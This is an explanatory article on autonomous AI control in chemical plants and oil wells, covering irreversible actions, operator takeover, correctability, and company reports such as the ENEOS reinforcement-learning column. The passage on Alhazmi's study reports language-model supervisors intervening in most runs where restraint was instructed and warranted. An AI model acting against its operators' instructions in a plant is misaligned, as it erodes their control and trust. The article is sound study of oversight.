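# Autonomous AI in Drilling, Reservoir Management and Process Control: Incidents, Human Takeover and Correctability

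## How plants and wells are controlled, and which actions cannot be undone

Chemical plants, gas plants and oil wells run under automatic control. A controller is any device or program that reads measurements, such as pressure, temperature, level or flow, and adjusts equipment, such as a valve, pump or motor, to reach a target. For decades engineers wrote the rules that controllers follow. Companies and researchers have begun to give some control tasks to AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error in a simulator.

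People still supervise these systems and remain responsible for them, but some mistakes in a plant or a well are permanent, and a supervisor who notices one late may have no useful way to respond. Most of the documented accidents in these industries involved conventional automation without machine learning. They are still informative about AI because an AI controller uses the same valves, acts on the same fluids and rock, and is supervised by the same operators.

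### The layers of control

Nearly all industrial control rests on PID control, a feedback rule that corrects one variable. Suppose an operator wants a tank to stay 60 per cent full. That 60 per cent is the setpoint, the target value the controller tries to hold. The difference between the setpoint and the measured level is the error, $e(t)$, and the rule turns it into a valve position, $u(t)$:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

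The first term responds to the present error. The integral keeps growing as long as an error persists, which removes the small steady offset that the first term alone would leave. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants for each loop, and in many loops they drop the last term, which leaves "PI" control. More than 95 per cent of the control loops in process plants use the rule, according to *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025).

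A PID loop works from one measurement, without information about the rest of the plant. Advanced process control (APC) uses a model of the process to coordinate several variables at once. In its best-known form, model predictive control, a computer predicts how the plant will respond over a future period and calculates the series of adjustments that best meets the targets within the limits. It makes the first adjustment, then repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. It usually acts by changing the setpoints of the PID loops. Operators see and adjust all this through the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main computer system for control, displays and alarms.

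An AI agent can sit above these layers or replace one. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe many designs that keep the PID loop. In some, the learning program retunes the loop's constants. In others, it sits higher up and picks setpoints for economic reasons, for example when electricity prices move about as fast as the process does, while a model predictive controller below it keeps the plant within its limits. One practical reason to keep the loop, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), is that plants already have PID loops as standard, so augmenting them avoids a more complex base layer. ENEOS Materials made the bolder choice of replacing the loop at a Japanese chemical plant, where a learned controller moves valves itself.

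The operator sits above the automatic layers. Alarms are meant to alert the operator when something leaves its normal range, but they don't change anything in the plant themselves. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says designers should set each alarm early enough for the operator to assess the situation and act. It also warns about alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

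If the operator does not bring the process back to normal, the safety instrumented system should intervene. This separate set of sensors, logic and valves brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The regulator, HSE, distinguishes two of its functions. A trip acts when the process has gone too far, for instance by shutting off a feed. An interlock blocks a dangerous command, whether it came from a person or the control system. HSE wants both to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, because the failure of a shared sensor or power supply could disable the controls and the safety system together. Safety engineers also calculate how much each layer of protection reduces risk, and their calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

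The last layers of protection are mostly physical. A relief valve opens when pressure pushes hard enough against it, with no software involved. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* lists relief devices alongside scrubbers, flares, and fire and gas systems.

These safeguards protect a plant only while they are switched on. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019), describes a plant that used steam pressure to push a hot caustic slurry through its vessels. The slurry tended to solidify if it stopped moving, so staff had switched the pressure control to manual to push harder and had bypassed the high-pressure interlock. They had also disabled the relief valves, which had leaked after earlier openings. During a partial power failure, the pressure rose far beyond what the equipment could hold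 and a vessel ruptured. The bulletin reports that the blast and escaping liquid injured 29 people. No AI was involved. Staff took each step to keep the product moving, but together the steps removed three layers of protection that had appeared independent.

### Fixed automation, learned controllers and language-model agents

The term "AI" covers very different programs, some of which are easier to predict than others. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers a useful way to divide them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or move physical equipment.

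Fixed automation, such as PID loops and the step-by-step logic in most safety systems, follows rules that an engineer wrote. The rules can be wrong, or complicated enough to surprise operators, but an engineer can read them afterwards and find the one that caused the problem.

A learned controller gets its rule from data or practice. The kind that matters most for valves and wells is the reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the most reward. Bloor and colleagues write the problem in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. At each time $t$ the plant is in a state $x_t$ (its temperatures, concentrations and so on), the agent applies a control $u_t$, and the plant moves to a new state with some randomness. Training searches for a policy $\pi$, a mapping from states to controls, that solves

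$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}\left[x_t\in\mathbb{X}_t\right]\ge 1-\delta_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the cost of one step, such as the distance from a setpoint or the energy used, and $\mathbb{X}_t$ is the set of acceptable states. The constraint allows the plant to leave that set with a small probability $\delta_t$. Common training methods are weaker because they satisfy constraints only on average over many runs, which the survey calls typically insufficient for most engineering systems. The survey adds that standard reinforcement learning has no built-in guarantee of stability, which means that disturbances die out instead of growing. Designers have to add one from classical control theory. Anything the engineers left out of the cost function has no influence on the policy.

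Language-model agents are newer in this setting. A large language model receives a text description of the plant and produces text, which the surrounding software turns into an action. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. CISA places predictive machine learning in the lower and middle layers of a plant and language models mostly in business networks, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Researchers are already testing them closer to the equipment. *OperAItor* (2026) is an open-source framework for AI operator agents in chemical plants, meant to keep a process running through faults.

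*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with a heat-producing reactor and a recycle stream. The model supervised ordinary PI loops that updated every 36 seconds. It could change nine setpoints within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, run one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not move valves directly. Before each setpoint change or loop switch took effect, a simulator ran the plant six hours ahead with and without it and blocked changes that made matters worse.

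Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with four model configurations. In five of the scenarios, the basic PI loops alone always ended in an emergency trip, and the language models prevented it in 59 of 60 runs. But PI loops alone are a weak baseline. Full conventional control, with all its coordinating loops switched on, never tripped in any scenario. It also made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres per run against roughly 990 to 1,060 for the language models. More worryingly, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right decision was to leave the plant alone, even though they had been told to show restraint and had a perfect six-hour forecast showing that the plant would recover. Only one of those 40 interventions caused a trip, but a real plant would have no perfect forecast, and the people watching would have to interpret each needless move.

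### Advisory mode and closed-loop mode

The same program can have very different consequences depending on how its output reaches the equipment. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. In closed-loop mode, its output moves the equipment without a person approving each action. The distinction predates AI. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023), a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, found that some automated drilling systems directly control hoisting, pipe rotation or well pressure, while others only support decisions.

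CISA makes much the same distinction between passive and active AI, and urges caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The Norwegian regulator, now named Havtil, expects the industry to move from passive to active AI gradually. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* summarises a review by the assurance company DNV, which expected AI to be used first in advisory roles such as maintenance planning, and in the longer term in control functions, including well control.

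In closed-loop mode, an operator can usually still override the system, which means replacing or stopping an automated action. Bypassing a protective function means disabling it, as the slurry plant's staff did with their interlock. A handoff is a transfer of control from automation to a person, or back. In advisory mode, nothing moves until a person agrees. How much safer this is than closed-loop mode depends on whether that person has the time and knowledge to disagree.

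### The pressure window of a well

Shutting a machine down is the natural response to doubt about it. In a well that response can cause the accident.

The rock around an oil well holds fluid in its pores, and the pressure of that fluid is called the pore pressure. While drilling, the crew pumps a dense liquid called mud down the drill pipe and back up the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole. The weight of the mud keeps the fluid in the rock. If the pressure in the well falls below the pore pressure, gas or liquid flows in, which is called a kick. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, the pressure in the well exceeds the fracture pressure, and the rock cracks and mud drains into it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014) points out that this can also lead to a kick, because the column of mud gets shorter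 as mud escapes and its pressure drops. The safe range between the pore pressure and the fracture pressure is called the drilling window.

An invented but realistic well shows how narrow the window can be. At a depth of 3,000 metres, mud of relative density 1.50 (one and a half times as dense as water) exerts

$$p = \rho g h = 1500 \times 9.81 \times 3000 \approx 44.1\ \text{million pascals} \approx 441\ \text{bar}$$

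While the pumps run, friction in the moving mud adds another 10 bar at the bottom of the well, for a total of 451. Suppose the pore pressure is 446 bar and the fracture pressure is 470. With the pumps on, the pressure at the bottom stays between these two limits, 5 bar above the pore pressure. When the pumps stop, the friction disappears and the pressure falls back to 441 bar, about 5 bar below the pore pressure.

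Crews stop the pumps every time they add a length of pipe to the drill string. In managed pressure drilling (MPD), a seal closes the top of the annulus, and an automatically controlled valve, the choke, holds back-pressure on the returning mud. *Managed Pressure Drilling 101*, a primer in the Journal of Petroleum Technology (JPT), gives the pressure at the bottom of the well as the sum of the pressure from the mud's weight, the friction pressure while the pumps run, and the back-pressure from the choke. The pressures for the invented well, in bar, are as follows.

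| Situation | Mud | Friction | Choke | Total | Position in the window (446 to 470) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps on, choke open | 441 | 10 | 0 | 451 | Inside, 5 above pore pressure |
| Pumps off, choke open | 441 | 0 | 0 | 441 | 5 too low: a kick can start |
| Pumps off, choke holding 10 | 441 | 0 | 10 | 451 | Inside |
| Pumps on, choke wrongly holding 30 | 441 | 10 | 30 | 481 | 11 too high: the rock can fracture |

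The choke therefore has to close as the pumps slow down and open as they speed up, as PetroWiki's *Managed pressure drilling* describes. A controller that shut itself off and left the choke open would put the well in the situation shown in the second row of the table.

In this example, the crew could use slightly heavier mud instead of the choke. A relative density of 1.53 gives about 450 bar with the pumps off and 460 with them on, both inside the window at this depth. But if the window were narrower, with the rock fracturing at 455 bar, no single density would work, because any mud heavy enough to exert 446 bar with the pumps off would exert at least 456 with them on. Weaker rock higher in the hole can impose an even tighter limit. National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) notes that pore and fracture pressures in the deep water of the Gulf of Mexico are often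 close together and hard to predict before drilling.

A safe state is a condition in which the process can remain without harm. For the invented well, this means 5 to 29 bar of back-pressure on a closed annulus. For chemical plants, HSE separates passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones that need continued effort, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. Active protection fails if the electricity or water supply fails. Stopping the slurry plant would have filled its pipes with solid.

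### Which actions cannot be undone

An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone at acceptable cost in the time available. The definition includes cost and time because a company can often spend months and a lot of money repairing damage that an operator could not fix the same night. The most useful way to classify these actions is by how long the harm takes to become irreversible.

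Some actions are final within seconds. The blowout preventer (BOP) is a stack of valves that can seal the well, as a last resort by cutting the drill pipe with steel blades. Nobody can rejoin the pipe from the rig floor. Gas that a relief valve has released to the air cannot be recovered either. Crews also cut pipe when they have more time to think. Weeks before the Macondo disaster of 2010, according to the National Academies, the same well took a kick at a depth of 13,250 feet and the pipe stuck during the response. The crew severed it at 12,147 feet, abandoned about 1,100 feet of hole with the pipe in it, and drilled around it. That choice was expensive but quite possibly right, because an irreversible action can be better than waiting.

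A BOP cannot always cut the drill string and seal the well. In the Ixtoc blowout off Mexico in 1979, the thickest part of the drill string was inside the BOP, and the blades could not cut it. The well took nine months to cap. Closing a BOP can also do damage. CSB notes that sealing the top of a well can lead to an underground blowout if the well is taking a kick and losing mud into fractured rock at the same time.

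Other harms, such as a runaway reaction, take hours to develop. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. The cooling system removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference, but the reaction rate climbs much faster, so above some temperature cooling can no longer keep up. An operator has several remedies before that point and perhaps none after it. The simulated plant illustrates the timescale, although the danger there was rising pressure. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, a change in the feed mixture at hour two drove the reactor to its pressure limit at about hour six under basic control. Product solidifying in a pipe also falls on this timescale, since the plant can still be blocked after it returns to normal temperature.

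An oil or gas reservoir often lies under a seal, a layer of tight rock that keeps the fluids from rising. Injecting fluid at too high a pressure can fracture the seal, and nobody can go down to repair it. Producing a well too fast can draw water up into the oil zone, where it reaches the well before the oil and leaves some of the oil behind. Lowering the rate later does not restore the original layers of oil and water. In both cases the early signs are slight, and clear readings may come years after the decisions that caused the damage.

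Damage to rock can also happen quickly, and attempts to control a well can cause it. In 1969, a crew in the Santa Barbara Channel let the pressure in a well fall below the pore pressure, and oil flowed in. According to the National Academies, the attempts to control the well led to blowouts through several breaches in the surrounding rock, up to the sea floor. Between 80,000 and 100,000 barrels of oil escaped.

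### What makes a controller correctable

Correctability is the degree to which people can notice, stop and change what a system is doing before the harm is done. AI theorists call a related property corrigibility and define it formally. For a plant or a well, correction requires that somebody notices the problem, that somebody has the authority and the means to act on it, and that enough time remains for the action to work. Failing any one of these is enough to lose the process. The time condition can be written as a sum:

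$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the fault until the damage is permanent, and $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time the process itself takes to respond.

A failure in a learned controller is harder to notice than a broken valve. Havtil warns that an AI system in a situation outside its training may well run normally and raise no alarm while its outputs are wrong. People then have to infer the failure from everything else they can see, and the more capable and complex a system is, the less well they understand it. The regulator concludes that the means of detection must be independent of the software that contains the AI, and that the industry should not expect to use the technology safely where no such means exists.

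Even a good independent check can miss harm that several moves cause together. Three of the 156 language-model runs in Alhazmi's study ended in a trip, at 11.6, 16.5 and 22 hours, although every move that reached the plant had passed the screening. The six-hour simulation tested moves one at a time, but their combined effect was that liquid slowly built up in one vessel or drained out of it. Better sensors would not have helped, because the simulator already had the exact state of the plant and every disturbance in progress. Alhazmi proposes screening whole sequences of moves over a longer horizon, which might have helped, and a handoff whenever the plant stops following the prediction.

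Operators' authority and means to take over from an AI depend partly on contracts and wiring. CISA advises owners to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, to leave that control with the operator, and to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. It warns that staff who rely on AI lose the skills needed for manual operation. Operators also need a safe state to move the plant to, and a stop button is enough only where stopping leads to one. For other processes, engineers have developed alternatives such as "safe parking", in which the controls move a disturbed plant to an intermediate operating point it can hold instead of shutting it down.

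Time is the condition people can change least once a fault has begun. Designers can add time in advance with larger vessels, slower permitted moves or wider margins, but each reduces production. In the invented well, the margin with the pumps running is 5 bar, equal to the pressure from about 35 metres of mud in a 3,000-metre column.

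## Company reports from chemical and gas plants run by AI

A reinforcement-learning agent has been moving two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since early 2022. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, runs it in closed-loop mode, so nobody approves each move. Nearly all the public evidence comes from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, the control-systems company that built the agent and now sells the technology. The two companies describe in detail how they introduced the agent and how much steam it saved, but they give few details about the occasions when people doubted it.

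### A column that operators ran by hand

The agent controls part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. This one separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady, or product quality drops. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible, because steam is expensive. Rain or snow can make both goals harder to meet by suddenly changing the air temperature, according to Yokogawa (2022).

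Staff at the plant recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews, that they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and with APC. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports Sakura's talk at a 2026 Yokogawa conference. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, so it looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work.

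This was a relatively safe place to start. Operators could leave the valves alone for a quarter of an hour, so they had minutes to notice a bad move. A mistake would probably waste steam or produce a batch of impure product. Operators could also take over the valves and run them as they always had.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the agent's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). They presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) and tested it on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues, from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. The plant recycles unused material, so a change in one part later disturbs another.

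Training starts from a reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, calls its design the key to reinforcement learning in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023) that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the agent. Matsubara, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium*, the partners' patent, give an example for a manufacturing plant:

$$\text{reward} = 100\times\text{yield} \;-\; 50\times\text{impurity ratio} \;-\; 10{,}000\times\text{number of alarms}$$

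If yield is expressed as a percentage, a single alarm cancels the reward for a perfect yield. But the formula has no penalty for coming close to an alarm, such as when a level is just short of its limit. The reward at Yokkaichi had to balance level, quality and waste heat, but the companies' accounts do not give its formula.

The next problem is how fast to change the policy. An agent that has seen little of a plant has poor estimates of which actions are good. If it switches completely to whatever looks best so far, it can land in conditions where its estimates are worse still, and training can fail. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) introduced a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy departs from the old one. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis at the Nara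 Institute, writes the value of a state $s$ under a new policy $\pi$ as

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(R_t-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\log\frac{\pi(a|s_t)}{\bar\pi(a|s_t)}\right)\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\bar\pi$ is the old policy. The inner sum measures how far the two policies differ. A small $\eta$ makes the penalty heavy. The policy that maximises this value is the old one, reweighted:

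$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}\pi_k(b|s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,b)}}$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ estimates the total reward, now and later, from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose an agent opens or closes a valve slightly with equal probability, and its latest estimate favours opening by 5 units. With $\eta = 0.1$, the probability of opening rises from 50 to 62 per cent. With $\eta = 1$ it jumps to 99 per cent, although the estimate may rest on a handful of trials.

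The program does not need a model of the plant to make this update. It keeps a score, $\Psi$, for each combination of state and action, sets the probability of an action in proportion to $e^{\eta\Psi}$, and corrects the score after each step it observes:

$$\Psi_{k+1}(s,a)=\Psi_k(s,a)+R+\gamma\,M\Psi_k(s')-M\Psi_k(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $M$ averages the scores of the actions in a state, giving more weight to the best ones. An action's score rises when it earns a good reward and leads to a promising state. According to Cui, one bad round of training also does less damage in theory than it would with the usual methods, because the guaranteed limit on the final error depends on the average error across rounds rather than the worst.

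The smoothing applies between rounds of training, so a smoothly trained policy can still command a large valve movement from one minute to the next. Preventing such movements requires limits outside the algorithm.

A real plant has far too many states for a table of scores. Cui's kernel method estimates the score of a new situation from its resemblance to stored ones:

$$\hat\Psi(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n\,k(x,\tilde x_n),\qquad k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\rho^2}$$

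Each $x$ combines a state and an action, the $\tilde x_n$ are stored samples, and the weights $\alpha_n$ come from training. The kernel $k$ equals 1 for identical situations and falls towards zero as they differ, at a rate that depends on $\rho$. To keep the store small, the program adds a sample only if the existing ones cannot reproduce it closely enough. For a simulated robot arm with ten joints, a regular grid of nine functions per joint would need about 143 billion terms, while the kernel method handled 40 joints with several thousand. With 40 joints it succeeded in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 22 and 2 per cent for two similar kernel methods without the penalty on policy change.

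In a situation unlike any stored sample, every kernel value, and therefore every action's score, is close to zero. The program still outputs a valve position, but nothing it has learned supports the choice. In principle, the test that decides whether to store a sample could also warn operators that the plant has left familiar conditions, but the companies do not mention such a warning in their accounts.

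"Factorial" refers to splitting the policy by actuator. A single agent choosing among five positions for each of eight valves would have $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations to consider, whereas eight agents with one valve each have 40 choices in total. In the patent, each agent controls its own devices and learns separately, but all can read the same sensors, and an agent can also receive the settings of valves it does not control. A whole plant needs this split, though it was hardly necessary at Yokkaichi, which had two valves.

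The split makes learning harder because each agent learns while the others are also changing, write Miao, Cui and colleagues (2023) in *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization*. They add that FKDPP can choose only among fixed steps, not from a continuous range of positions. Because the agents learned together, an engineer who corrects such a system by retraining or switching off one agent changes the conditions in which the others learned.

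*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a version with a faster kernel approximation on a commercial simulator of the vinyl acetate plant. This version learned a stable policy, made more product, and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. Yokogawa had also tried its algorithm in 2019 on a physical training rig in which water flows through three tanks. The company advertises that the algorithm needs few learning trials, but people have to prepare those trials, and *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* reports that much of the time spent setting up reinforcement learning goes on trial-and-error tuning.

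*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* notes that reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the agent reaches the plant. Model predictive control instead solves a new optimisation problem at every step. With reinforcement learning, reviewers can therefore examine a finished policy before anyone connects it. The patent allows agents to keep learning on the running plant. At Yokkaichi, however, the companies describe training on a simulator, followed by numbered stages and a new version, which suggests that the policy stays fixed between releases.

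### From advice to control

The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the agent on it. Engineers then compared the agent's behaviour with past operating data, including periods when the column had problems, and with live data. They also asked veteran operators if the agent's instructions were satisfactory. Sakura said the agent received more training when a behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

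For the next six months the agent ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If they kept to their old 15-minute interval, they judged roughly 17,500 recommendations. Neither company reports in these accounts what share the operators rejected, which would show how often experienced people disagreed with the agent.

An advisory period, however long, tests the agent and the operator together. When the operator rejects a recommendation, no one sees how it would have affected the plant. The conditions it would have led to appear for the first time in closed-loop mode.

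ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa moved to closed-loop mode with several protections in place. Rule-based limits constrained the agent's output. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and the companies prepared a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop the agent and return to conventional DCS operation. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Safety standards determine how independent those barriers must be.

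The agent then ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa made a slightly weaker claim in its announcement at the time, that "basically, no human intervention was required".

In the plant interviews, one member of the team said that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because the agent did things with the valves that they had not thought of. Neither account mentions these calls. The operators had the means to stop the AI, but evidently some of them wanted permission first. Yokogawa does not report what they had seen or what answer they got. The absence of takeovers is therefore partly due to operators' hesitation to interrupt a closely watched demonstration, and not only to how the agent behaved.

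The operators' difficulty was understandable. A colleague described the agent's unfamiliar moves as a source of new know-how, since the agent can work both valves at once and a person cannot. But a clever unfamiliar move is hard to tell from a wrong one, at least until the column responds. The operators at Yokkaichi could wait for that response.

Thirty-five days is also a short test. If takeovers happened at random at a steady rate of one every 12 days, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of going 35 days without one. The test is therefore good evidence against a rate that high, but it cannot rule out a takeover every month or two. The longer record is more valuable. A new version of the agent started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over about a year it handled seasonal temperature differences of around 40°C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By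 2026, according to Sakura, it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. By the same calculation, four years without a problem is good evidence against a rate as high as one every 16 months or so, but only if "problem" means the same thing throughout and the agent did not change much.

It is not entirely clear whether the model changed. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown, but the interviews describe a new version after the 2022 shutdown. These could both be true if the new version was a small revision or the modifications came later. This matters to anyone who wants to use an agent for decades, because every plant changes as its owners repair and replace parts.

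The best-known result is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, this figure covers only the steam that the plant had used to hold the liquid level. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the total saving would be 10 per cent. Manual control is a fair comparison because staff had tried conventional automation and given up, but the result does not show how the agent would compare with a better conventional controller.

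The agent keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target. The team would like to reach 2 per cent and is confident enough to experiment. One member said that if a new model fails, they can go straight back to the current one, which this person called 100 per cent reliable. Handing control back to people, however, gets harder with time. Operators once made around 96 rounds of adjustments a day, but an operator hired after 2022 may never have made any. The companies describe the return to conventional operation as simple, but don't mention practising it regularly.

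Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals producer, uses an AI system called COMPAS in advisory mode. The system learned from more than a million simulated operating conditions and recommends settings for plants in Marl and Antwerp within seconds. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications. Part of the saving comes from cutting the margin that operators keep between the product's actual and required purity. The system helps only when operators follow its recommendations, and the company does not report how often they do.

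### Several agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa's algorithm has since been used at a much larger site, oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal there. This process removes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous, from raw natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs both gases, steam heats the amine to drive them off, and pumps recirculate it.

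Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's existing control system so that they could use its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, extending them section by section until they controlled the core of the process. In initial results reported by Yokogawa (2025), the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and around 5 per cent less power. The company was still carrying out its detailed evaluation at the time.

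The savings come from running the unit with amine and steam closer to the minimum it needs. With too little of either, more hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas, which affects safety as well as cost and is a more serious problem than impure butadiene in a column. The reward or the surrounding rules therefore have to keep the agents from going below that minimum.

Yokogawa also reports "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention". So operators still step in, but the announcement doesn't give the number of interventions or the reasons for them. It also doesn't mention an advisory period like the one at Yokkaichi, or explain what happens if operators stop one agent and leave the rest running, which is where coordinated agents differ most from a single agent. If the other agents learned to rely on the stopped one, the safest response may be to stop them all, and operators would then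 have to take over the whole unit by hand at once.

### Agents for abnormal situations

In June 2026 the American control systems supplier Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a platform meant to detect developing problems in a plant and deal with them on the operator's behalf. Honeywell demonstrated it live at petrochemicals company Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Honeywell's head of process automation said the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production". Borouge called the demonstration a proof of concept and plans further work before deciding how widely to use it.

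Borouge's chief operating officer also described the work at Ruwais as the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although the agent at Yokkaichi had already been running for four years. The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili look for cheaper ways to run a plant that is working normally, while those at Ruwais act when something is going wrong.

Normal operation gives an agent plenty of data, and engineers can check a simulator against it every day. Serious upsets are rare and each is different, so engineers have much less data to check the simulator against when its accuracy matters most. A poor move in normal operation usually wastes energy, but during an upset it can use up the time in which another remedy would have worked, or hide the symptoms a person would have used to diagnose the problem.

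Stopping the agent also has different consequences from stopping an energy-saving one, which leaves the operator with a steady plant. An operator who stops an agent in the middle of an upset takes over a plant whose conditions are still changing, with valves in positions the operator did not choose and a diagnosis nobody has explained. This is the hardest kind of handoff, and operators get less practice at it because the agent's earlier success makes it rarer. Honeywell expects the platform to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced staff run plants as well as veterans do. That may be true on an ordinary day, but when the agent fails, the person taking over may have less experience than today's operators and more equipment to watch.

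Researchers have tried narrower versions of the task in simulation. Kubosawa and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to recover the vinyl acetate plant from a change in ethylene feed pressure. They first used knowledge of the plant to work out by hand which setpoint to change. The agent read seven sensor values and adjusted only that setpoint. An agent that also had to detect and diagnose the problem could make many more kinds of mistake.

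An agent can also respond to problems that do not exist, as the language models in Alhazmi's tests often did. Researchers can discover this in a simulator by rerunning the plant without the intervention, which is impossible at a real plant. If an agent acts and the plant recovers, the intervention looks successful whether or not it was needed, so a company that counts "abnormal situations resolved" will count the false alarms too. A fairer trial would have operators handle the upset while the agent only records what it would have done, and then compare the two.

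### What the companies do not count

All these reports measure what the AI was meant to improve: steam, amine, emissions, quality and workload. They are good evidence that the agents work and can save a lot of energy, and the evidence from Yokkaichi covers years. Assessing correctability requires different data, most of which should be easy to collect. A DCS normally logs operators' actions, so ENEOS Materials could count how often operators stopped the agent after the first 35 days. It could also count how often the rule-based limits blocked the agent's commands. A blocked command is a kind of near miss, and a rising number of them would be an early sign that the policy no longer suited the plant.

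A low count of overrides could mean that the agent rarely errs, that operators rarely notice its errors, or that they notice and phone a manager instead. Incident registers and interviews with operators give more direct evidence of whether operators notice errors and how they respond. But a count that included the reason for each override would at least distinguish stops for maintenance from stops made in alarm, which the phrase "a significant decrease" does not do.

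FKDPP won a Vaaler Award in 2025, a trade prize that a panel of engineers judges on an innovation's significance, novelty and breadth of use, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*. Those criteria do not include a record of stops or failures, so the award does not supply the missing figures either.

The largest gap is in projects that were never announced. Suppliers announce agents that work, but a company that trains one, dislikes its recommendations and drops it has little reason to tell anyone. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many companies tried. Even at Yokkaichi, it is unclear what became of the plans that followed the first results. JSR promised to control more operations with AI, and the plant's team hoped to use the agent on polymerisation, the harder process downstream that turns butadiene into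 rubber. Sakura's 2026 account still describes the original column and its two valves. The company may have tried polymerisation and failed, postponed it, or decided that the risk was too high, and knowing which would help the next plant.

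## Company reports of wells drilled by autonomous systems

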